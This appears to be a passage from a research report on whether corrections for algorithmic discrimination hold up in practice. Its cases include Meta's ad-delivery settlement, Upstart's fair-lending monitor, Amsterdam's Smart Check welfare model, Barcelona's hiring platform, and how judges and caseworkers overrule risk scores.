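These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible shares, which outsiders cannot see. The researchers used the average delivery of the corrected ads, which partly assumes what they wanted to test. If the system pushed every ad in the same wrong direction, the corrected ads would still look accurate. But the change in who saw the ads does not depend on that estimate. The hair-product ad, which the researchers expected the software to show mainly to Black women, gives the clearest picture:

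| Label on the hair-product ad | Impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The middle row is the best evidence that the legal duty mattered. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads, but no court required it to meet targets for them. For the same ad, the system corrected much less when Meta was acting voluntarily than when it was legally required to meet targets. If Black users made up 42% of the eligible audience, as the researchers estimated, the variance for employment and credit ads was still above 10%. This comparison rests on one ad, which the researchers ran three times under each label. They could not see Meta's settings, so they could not establish why the voluntary version was weaker.

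Averaged over all 36 pairs, the correction reduced the labelled ads' reach by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it than before. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget differently, and report that this reached more people from every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to the advertiser. The loss of reach therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for equal delivery. The settlement's targets covered neither reach nor cost, so it gave Meta no reason to choose the better design.

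The Meta case went further towards a changed outcome than any of the outside audits of face analysis, health scores, tax checks or police searches. Researchers found a difference, a government compelled a correction, and an independent experiment showed that the correction changed what the software did. But nobody has measured whether more people from the neglected groups applied for the advertised homes or moved into them.

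Meta's obligation to meet the targets was due to end in June 2026, when the court's oversight ended. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from the end of 2024. No published test appears to compare delivery before and after June 2026, so it is unclear whether Meta still corrects housing ads as strongly, and the results for employment and credit ads are a reason to doubt it. Anyone with an advertising account could check by repeating the paired test, which needs no access to Meta's data.

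### Choosing among loan models

Lenders face a different kind of duty, with no target for the final ratio. Under the traditional test for disparate impact, a court asks whether a model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need, and whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. A lender that ignores such an alternative could be liable even if its current model predicts well.

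To look for one, the lender trains many models with different settings and combinations of inputs, discards those that predict much worse, and compares the impact ratios of the rest. Three invented models, each applied to 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, show what the lender has to decide:

| Model | Prediction error | Approved from A | Approved from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
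| Current | 10.0% | 600 | 480 | 0.80 |
| First alternative | 10.1% | 600 | 528 | 0.88 |
| Second alternative | 10.8% | 590 | 549 | 0.93 |

The same search affects applicants differently depending on how much accuracy the lender will give up. A lender that accepts no loss keeps the current model. One that accepts a loss of 0.2 points switches to the first alternative and approves 48 more people from B. One that accepts a loss of a full point picks the second and approves 69 more.

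### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart, an American lending platform, disagreed with its monitor on that question. Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, partly from information about their education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, argued that using this information penalised people who had attended historically Black colleges and colleges that serve many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the finding. But that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would act as monitor, examining the model and publishing the results. The CFPB separately required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models. Neither arrangement required Upstart to adopt such a model.

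The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. But it found that in early 2021 and again in early 2022, Black applicants' impact ratio for approvals was below 0.90, the threshold at which it began looking for alternatives.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two candidate models with the one Upstart was using. Both candidates raised the impact ratio for Black applicants, but the public version omits the amounts.

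| | First candidate (Model 2) | Second candidate (Model 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the model's error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Impact ratio at least 0.90 for every group tested | No | Yes |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly. This assumption is false and makes any other model look worse. Upstart would have earned fees from the extra loans, while the lenders and investors who fund them would have borne the expected loss.

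Relman Colfax considered the first candidate good enough because its error score fell within the existing model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart objected to this method. Suppose each model is tested on five sets of borrowers. The existing model's error scores are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, and the alternative's score is 3 points worse on every set. The existing model's average is 100, give or take about 3.5 points, so the alternative's average of 103 is within the margin. Upstart compares the two models on each set, which shows that the alternative is clearly worse.

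Upstart's method is better for detecting a loss of accuracy, because comparing the models on the same borrowers removes the variation between sets of borrowers. But a consistent difference of 3 points may be too small to matter to a lender's business. The monitor's range does not measure whether a difference matters either, because it narrows as more tests are run. By the monitor's own calculation, it could be 10 points or about 5. A limit fixed in advance would be easier to defend. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders already have one. If they would not rebuild a model over a 5% drop in performance, they also accept a less discriminatory model that performs up to 5% worse.

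The monitor also tested whether small differences in accuracy persist. It trained a model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on borrowers from early 2019. This suggests that the measured loss in accuracy can mostly disappear in use, but the test used a simplified model, and the monitor had partly used the later data to choose which inputs to drop.

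Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor never recommended adopting the first candidate model, but it did recommend using the method for future updates. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. Upstart now tests each update for disparate impact and searches for alternatives when an impact ratio is below 0.90, though it planned to use its newest search method mainly for ratios below 0.80. It had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores before the monitoring began.

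Upstart refused the rule for deciding when an alternative model is accurate enough. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that a lender which insists on equal accuracy may rarely or never adopt a less discriminatory model, because the existing model was built to score well on accuracy. In a published statement on the final report, Upstart said it had offered its own alternative and claimed it could substantially reduce disparities in approvals. The monitor did not validate that claim. After more than three years of monitoring, Upstart had much better procedures, but no verified evidence showed that the approval gap had narrowed.

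### What happened when New York warned its landlords

The Meta and Upstart cases each involve a single company that agreed to outside scrutiny under pressure. An ideal test of whether the threat of enforcement reduces discrimination would apply that threat to randomly chosen organisations. Fang, Guess and Humphreys (2019) ran this kind of test in *Can the Government Deter Discrimination?*, but on decisions made by people rather than software.

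Between April 2012 and December 2013, white, Black and Hispanic testers with matching incomes, jobs and credit scores arranged to view the same New York flats. Once all three had an appointment, the researchers randomly assigned the landlord or broker to one of three groups. A city official phoned the first group to remind them of fair housing law. The second group got the reminder and a warning of penalties of up to $250,000, and the third got no call. The testers then viewed the flat and recorded whether they received a follow-up call or an offer. The sample contained 653 landlords and brokers.

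Without a warning, 21.3% of white testers got a follow-up call, compared with 14.9% of Hispanic testers. For offers, the figures were 11.3% and 6.4%. Black testers also did worse than white testers, but those gaps could have been due to chance. The table shows how the calls changed each gap, in percentage points:

| Gap compared with white testers | Reminder of the law | Reminder and penalties |
|---|---|---|
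| Hispanic testers, follow-up calls | −3.7 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic testers, offers | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| Black testers, follow-up calls | −0.6 | +2.0 |
| Black testers, offers | −0.4 | +1.8 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual level. The largest (p = 0.056) would have closed the whole gap in follow-up calls for Hispanic testers, but with so many comparisons, one result this close to significance would not be surprising by chance alone. Fang and colleagues note that even their unusually large experiment was too small to reliably detect effects of about 6 points. The experiment therefore does not settle whether warnings work, and it provides no evidence that they helped Black applicants.

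The experiment is weak evidence about software for other reasons too. Every landlord was subject to the same law and only the reminder varied, so the study measures the effect of a phone call rather than of liability. A landlord can also start treating visitors fairly within hours of the call. A company that receives the same warning may not know that its model treats groups unequally, and it would need group data and engineers to change the result. But enforcement may work better for software in the long run. Fang and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment is weak where violations are hard to identify, and a model's decisions are easier to record and compare than a broker's choice of whom to call back. A regulator could test this by telling randomly chosen lenders that it will examine their models next year, then comparing their approvals with those of other lenders.

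### Duties in the United States in December 2026

The federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact to make organisations correct unintended differences. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination, and the Justice Department has declared the federal guidelines for employers unconstitutional. These changes especially weaken the legal pressure on lenders to search for less discriminatory loan models. Relman Colfax assumed in its recommendations that a court might hold a lender liable for ignoring such a model, but for most personal loans the regulation no longer supports that claim. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but only to housing-related credit and services.

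Congress has not changed the statutes, so Title VII still lets rejected applicants sue over disparate impact and win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that the employer refuses to adopt. The duty to correct hiring software therefore depends mostly on private lawsuits and state law.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important of those lawsuits. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor can be liable as the agent of employers that delegate screening to it. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against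 the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

Workday also argued that California's civil rights law does not apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this "odd" for a company based in California and said the argument would expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries. None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated. But if the vendor theory prevails, the company that can retrain the model for all its customers will be liable, whereas Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who may be unable to change the software.

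California has gone further than the federal government in linking audits to corrections. Its Civil Rights Council's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's ban on employment discrimination to automated decision systems. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a serious gap and ignored it would be in a worse position than one that corrected it. The rules don't require employers to reach a specific impact ratio.

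Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI set a more direct duty for developers and users of such systems, who must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. In August 2025, lawmakers failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026. The duty did not apply before then, so the act could not have changed earlier decisions.

### Duties in the European Union

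The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty applies to the data, and the Act sets no limit on differences in outcomes between groups. A provider might rebalance its data, document the work and still sell a system with a poor impact ratio.

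The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until then, applicants have to rely on older equality laws, which already prohibit unjustified indirect discrimination at work on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Researchers could use the delay to record selection rates under current software, since without figures from before December 2027 nobody will be able to tell whether the new duties reduced the differences between groups.

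### For and against liability for unintended disparities

Supporters of liability point out that software has no motives, so if the law punishes only intentional discrimination, a company can avoid responsibility by never looking at its results. The company is also best placed to search for a fairer model, since applicants have neither the model nor the data. Meta's weaker correction of employment and credit ads suggests that voluntary promises are a poor substitute for enforceable ones. Upstart's case suggests the same, because the company accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but refused the one that would most often have required it to change models.

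The Justice Department mainly objects that liability for unequal results pushes organisations towards racial preferences. A company may adjust its model until the disparities look small enough to avoid liability, whether or not the original differences were justified. Searching for less discriminatory models addresses part of this objection, because the search has no target ratio and a lender may keep a model with a large disparity if every alternative would be substantially less accurate. But the lender still chooses between models based on their effects on racial groups, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* leaves some doubt about how far employers may do the same.

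Liability can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Meta passed the cost of its correction to advertisers, whose ads reached fewer users. Upstart's investors might have earned less. These losses may be justified, but a court or regulator that looks only at the gap between groups will miss them. Meta's targets could have included a minimum reach for ads, and a rule for lenders could count approvals for every group.

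Even supporters share the practical objection that the standard is uncertain. Relman Colfax concedes that one court might require an alternative to be exactly as accurate as the existing model, while another might require one less accurate than the monitor itself would have recommended. Upstart and its critics jointly asked regulators to explain how lenders should search for alternatives and when they should adopt them. Fixed numbers are clearer, as Meta's settlement shows, but they give a company an incentive to meet them as cheaply as possible. Regulators could reduce both problems by stating how much accuracy or profit a company must be willing to give up, then checking the effect on people with tests the company does not control.

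## Do corrections last from design to final decision?

How an organisation treats people depends partly on choices made before and after a model is trained, and any of these choices can undo a correction to the model. Before training, someone decides what the model should predict and which records it should learn from. Afterwards, someone sets the cut-off, and staff decide when to overrule the result. The engineer who made the correction may never find out that one of these choices undid it.

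### Where a correction can be lost

Suppose a company develops a risk score for welfare applications and a city buys it. The table lists the stages between the city's goal and its decisions about applicants.

| Stage | What can undo a correction | Record an auditor would need | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The city uses a tool for offering help to look for fraud | Approved purpose and a log of actual uses | City leadership |
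| Quantity predicted | The model predicts past suspicions instead of real errors | Definition of the label, checked against a second measure | City and vendor |
| Data | Current applicants differ from people in the training records | Make-up of both populations | City for the records, vendor for how it used them |
| Model | The vendor retrains without the correction | Every version, with results by group | Vendor |
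| Threshold | A manager lowers the cut-off | Dated cut-offs, with reasons and approvals | Whoever set it |
| Purchase | The vendor tested the model only on another city's applicants | A test on the buyer's own applicants, and the buyer's settings | Vendor and city |
| Use by staff | Staff overrule the score more often for one group | Score, final decision and reason in each case | City managers |
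| Later change | New rules or new applicants bring the gap back | The same test, repeated on fixed dates | Whoever the contract makes responsible for monitoring |

Errors at the first two stages are easy to miss because the model may work as intended. The hospital risk score, for instance, predicted cost accurately, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. A system's goal can also change once it is in use. The Dutch benefits office uses software to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them personal help. The Dutch Court of Audit warned in May 2025 that staff who look for abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). Wrongly flagging a parent does little harm if it leads to an offer of help but much more if it leads to an investigation,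 so a model that is fair enough for offering help may not be fair enough for finding abuse.

### Small gaps at several stages

Gaps that look harmless at each stage can be serious in combination. In this example, an employer puts 1,000 applicants from each of two groups through three screens:

| Screen | Pass rate, group A | Pass rate, group B | Impact ratio | Left from A | Left from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
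| CV software | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 500 | 450 |
| Online test | 50% | 45% | 0.9 | 250 | 203 |
| Interview | 40% | 36% | 0.9 | 100 | 73 |

If applicants must pass three screens in sequence, each with an impact ratio of 0.9, every screen passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails it. If a different vendor supplies each screen and publishes its ratio, all three vendors can truthfully report a pass. Stages can also offset each other, since a ratio of 0.8 followed by one of 1.25 gives an overall ratio of 1.

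The ratios multiply because each pass rate counts only the people who reached that screen. If each vendor instead tests its tool on all applicants, groups can still pass the full set of screens at different rates, even when every tool's ratio is perfect. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that components that are each fair can form an unfair system. The paper mainly uses a standard called individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, but extends its results to many measures that compare groups.

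Suppose two tests each pass 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B. In group A, the same 50 people pass both tests, perhaps because they took a course that teaches both skills. In group B, only 25 people pass both. An employer that requires both tests selects 50 people from A and 25 from B, an impact ratio of 0.5. If it accepts anyone who passes either test, it selects 50 from A and 75 from B, which puts A at a disadvantage. The tests are the same in both cases, so an auditor has to know how the employer combines them.

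Dwork and Ilvento also showed that components that look unfair can form a fair system. One test might pass 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and another 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Each would fail if audited separately, but an employer that assigned each applicant to one of them by coin toss would select 50% of each group.

### Amsterdam's plan for a fair welfare model

Few organisations disclose enough for outsiders to follow a correction through these stages. Amsterdam did for Smart Check, a model it built to choose welfare applications for investigation. The city gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and two media partners. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*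 notes that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate in the caseworker's place. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to spare people debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*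 (2025).

The Smart Check model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city's own guide, attributes bias in many models to their use of sensitive information such as age or gender. The city also chose a type of model that lets people trace each score to its inputs.

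The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and planned to train staff not to trust it too readily. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them, did not. Its comments led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring all of them was disproportionate, but the city went ahead anyway.

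### The first bias and its correction

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The judgements were partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice behind them.

For a first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city's chosen measure of fairness was the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures for the original model:

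| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that investigators considered about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. As with COMPAS, the base rates were too far apart for any correction to equalise every measure.

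The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city gave non-Western nationals less weight among the training cases worth investigating and more weight among the rest. The corrected model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of non-Western nationals and other people, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

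The correction addressed only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that it widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. It also widened the gap between groups in how often a flag was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women.

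### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences (from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or April to July according to the Algorithm Register). The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first test. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

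The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and it was trained on records in which over half of the cases were worth investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. This probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cut-off was too low and would have been easy to raise.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed or the reweighting may have overcorrected, and chance may also have played a part. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women (22% more), the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4). If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, also 22% more, the difference would be significant (z = 2.1). More data would have helped to settle this. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more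 months to test and refine the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. His decision protected applicants from an unproven model but returned them to caseworkers whom the city's test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

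In 2024 Groot Wassink's office drafted a letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, which announced a plan to measure this human bias. Investigators would check some randomly chosen cases as well as suspicious ones. This is a good design because investigators otherwise learn only about people someone already suspects. The city also promised a report on human bias, but by mid-2025 it had postponed it several times.

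The public record of Smart Check is out of date as well. The city last edited its register entry in September 2025 and marked the model as out of use. But the entry still says that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects cases better than staff do. It does not mention the pilot's results.

### When an agency buys its software

Amsterdam could inspect its own model, but Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs through seven stages, from the employer's job description to its final choice.

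Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, so the process as a whole looks fair. The shortlists looked fair for part-time jobs but not for better ones:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |

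The audit could not establish what caused these gaps. An analyst at the agency chooses search terms, TalentClue ranks the candidates, and the analyst then draws up a shortlist. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records when they do. The agency also keeps no record of the search terms, the candidates the search left out, or the reasons for rejecting candidates. TalentClue did not disclose how it matches people to jobs, and employers do not systematically report whom they hire. The data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience, so differences in qualifications might explain some of the gaps.

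The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the agency documented no attempt to correct it. The overall shortlisting rate fell by half, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so something else must have narrowed it further. A vendor that had updated its software in those years could have claimed credit for the improvement.

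### Judges and caseworkers who can overrule a score

In laboratory experiments, people often repeated a model's bias in their own decisions or overruled recommendations they should have kept. Field studies of judges and caseworkers show that discretion can widen a racial gap in one place and narrow it in another.

Kentucky judges decide whether defendants must put up money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, the state classed risk scores of 0 to 5 as low, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. A law passed that year made release without money the default for low and moderate scores. Judges could depart from this default if they gave a reason, according to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a presentation on the law. So a defendant with 13 points got a lenient recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their risks were almost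 the same.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without algorithmic recommendations. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, probably because judges who follow the recommendation get less of the blame if the defendant later commits a crime. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Suppose that, among defendants with the same score, judges would release 40 out of 100 in each group without a recommendation, but 60 white and 50 Black defendants with one. More defendants in both groups would be released, but the release rate for Black defendants would now be 10 percentage points lower.

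When someone reports child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners receive a score for the risk to the child and decide whether to investigate. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared four years of the screeners' decisions with what the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points under the screeners' decisions and would have been 20 under the score alone.

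Screeners know things that a score based on old records leaves out. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a relative who called to say that a couple used cocaine and kept a filthy house. A visitor had found the house clean and the mother sober for a year, though the father said he was using drugs again. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on historical data and particular risk factors.

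As in the experiment with professors and teachers, a smaller gap does not prove better judgement. Suppose a score alone would select 60% of Black children and 40% of white children. If screeners ignored the score in half of the cases and selected 50% of each group at random in those cases, the gap would fall from 20 points to 10. To rule this out, researchers have to look at errors or at what happened to the children.

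Rittenhouse (2026) examined how decisions changed when Allegheny County introduced the tool, and found that it reduced racial gaps in which reports the county investigated and how often it removed children from their homes. The pattern of errors suggests that Black and white children both benefited. Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the score alone, while Rittenhouse found that using the score reduced the gap that existed in earlier human decisions. Both findings can be true if the screeners and the score made different mistakes.

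Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial at another child protection agency, where a tool let workers see risk scores for randomly chosen cases. Access to the tool halved racial disparities in harm to children and made workers less likely to investigate low-risk Black children unnecessarily. Workers did not simply follow the scores. An early analysis of the trial found that those with the tool investigated fewer of the families it rated high-risk than those without it did. This trial is the strongest evidence that software can reduce a real disparity through the people who use it, because random assignment rules out most other explanations and the researchers measured harm with outside data on children's health.

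The difference between Kentucky and Allegheny County depends partly on what each study compared. Albright compared defendants with the same score, so any uneven use of discretion appears as a new racial gap. Cheng and colleagues started from scores that already differed by race, so discretion could cancel part of the difference. The screeners also had fresh details about each family, and the caseworkers in the transcripts talked their decisions through with colleagues. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, had a default that protected them from blame, and one said it was hard to defer to a mathematical model they did not really understand. An agency therefore can't assume that a human reviewer will preserve a correction.

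### Who answers for a shared system

When several organisations share a system, each sees only part of it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what an organisation can see its "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that traditional approaches to accountability often assume more central control than such chains have. The problem is growing with language models. Each company that passes on a model can add hidden instructions that the others cannot see, according to *Position is Power* (2025).

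In Barcelona, TalentClue knows how its search ranks people, the agency's analysts know which terms they typed, and employers know whom they hired. None of them can calculate how each stage contributed to the final result. Even full knowledge of one stage might not be enough, because a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under this approach, TalentClue would be responsible for its ranking and for offering a filter by sex, the agency for its search terms and missing records, and employers for their requirements and final choices.

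This division is fair to the companies but hard on a rejected candidate, who would have to work out which company caused the rejection. A simpler rule would make the organisation that uses the system responsible to the candidate for the whole result, and let it recover the cost from a vendor at fault. Buyers would then have a reason to demand test results and access to records before signing a contract. Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get these, so vendors would still need duties of their own.

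### Records and repeated tests

Better logging would have solved much of the problem in Barcelona. If the agency had stored each search, the candidates it returned and the resulting shortlist, an auditor could have calculated an impact ratio for every stage. But 24% of the agency's records did not state the candidate's sex, and search logs would not have supplied it.

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems perform after sale. Galdón-Clavell points out that the organisation using the software holds much of the necessary data on hiring. A contract could require the buyer to send selection rates by group to the vendor, and the vendor to announce each new version before installing it. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring in addition to periodic audits. Audit companies such as her own, Eticas, could sell this monitoring, but her results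 support the recommendation, since audits of Barcelona Activa in 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions.

Monthly tests produce false alarms, just as tests of hundreds of jobs do. At the usual 5% significance level, a system that treats groups equally has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A city could use a stricter level, or act only when a gap persists for several months. It should also keep some comparison with human decisions. Lighthouse Reports notes that Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

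*Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping can also change the work it describes. Caseworkers who have to justify every override may stop overruling bad scores, or write the same acceptable reason each time. An auditor can check for this by comparing the stated reasons with the pattern of decisions.

Monitoring reduces discrimination only if someone is able and willing to act on the results. Amsterdam decided before its pilot what it would measure, and Groot Wassink stopped the model when the results were bad. In December 2026, a year and a half after the Court of Audit criticised its software, the Dutch benefits office was still using it and had not entered it in the public register.
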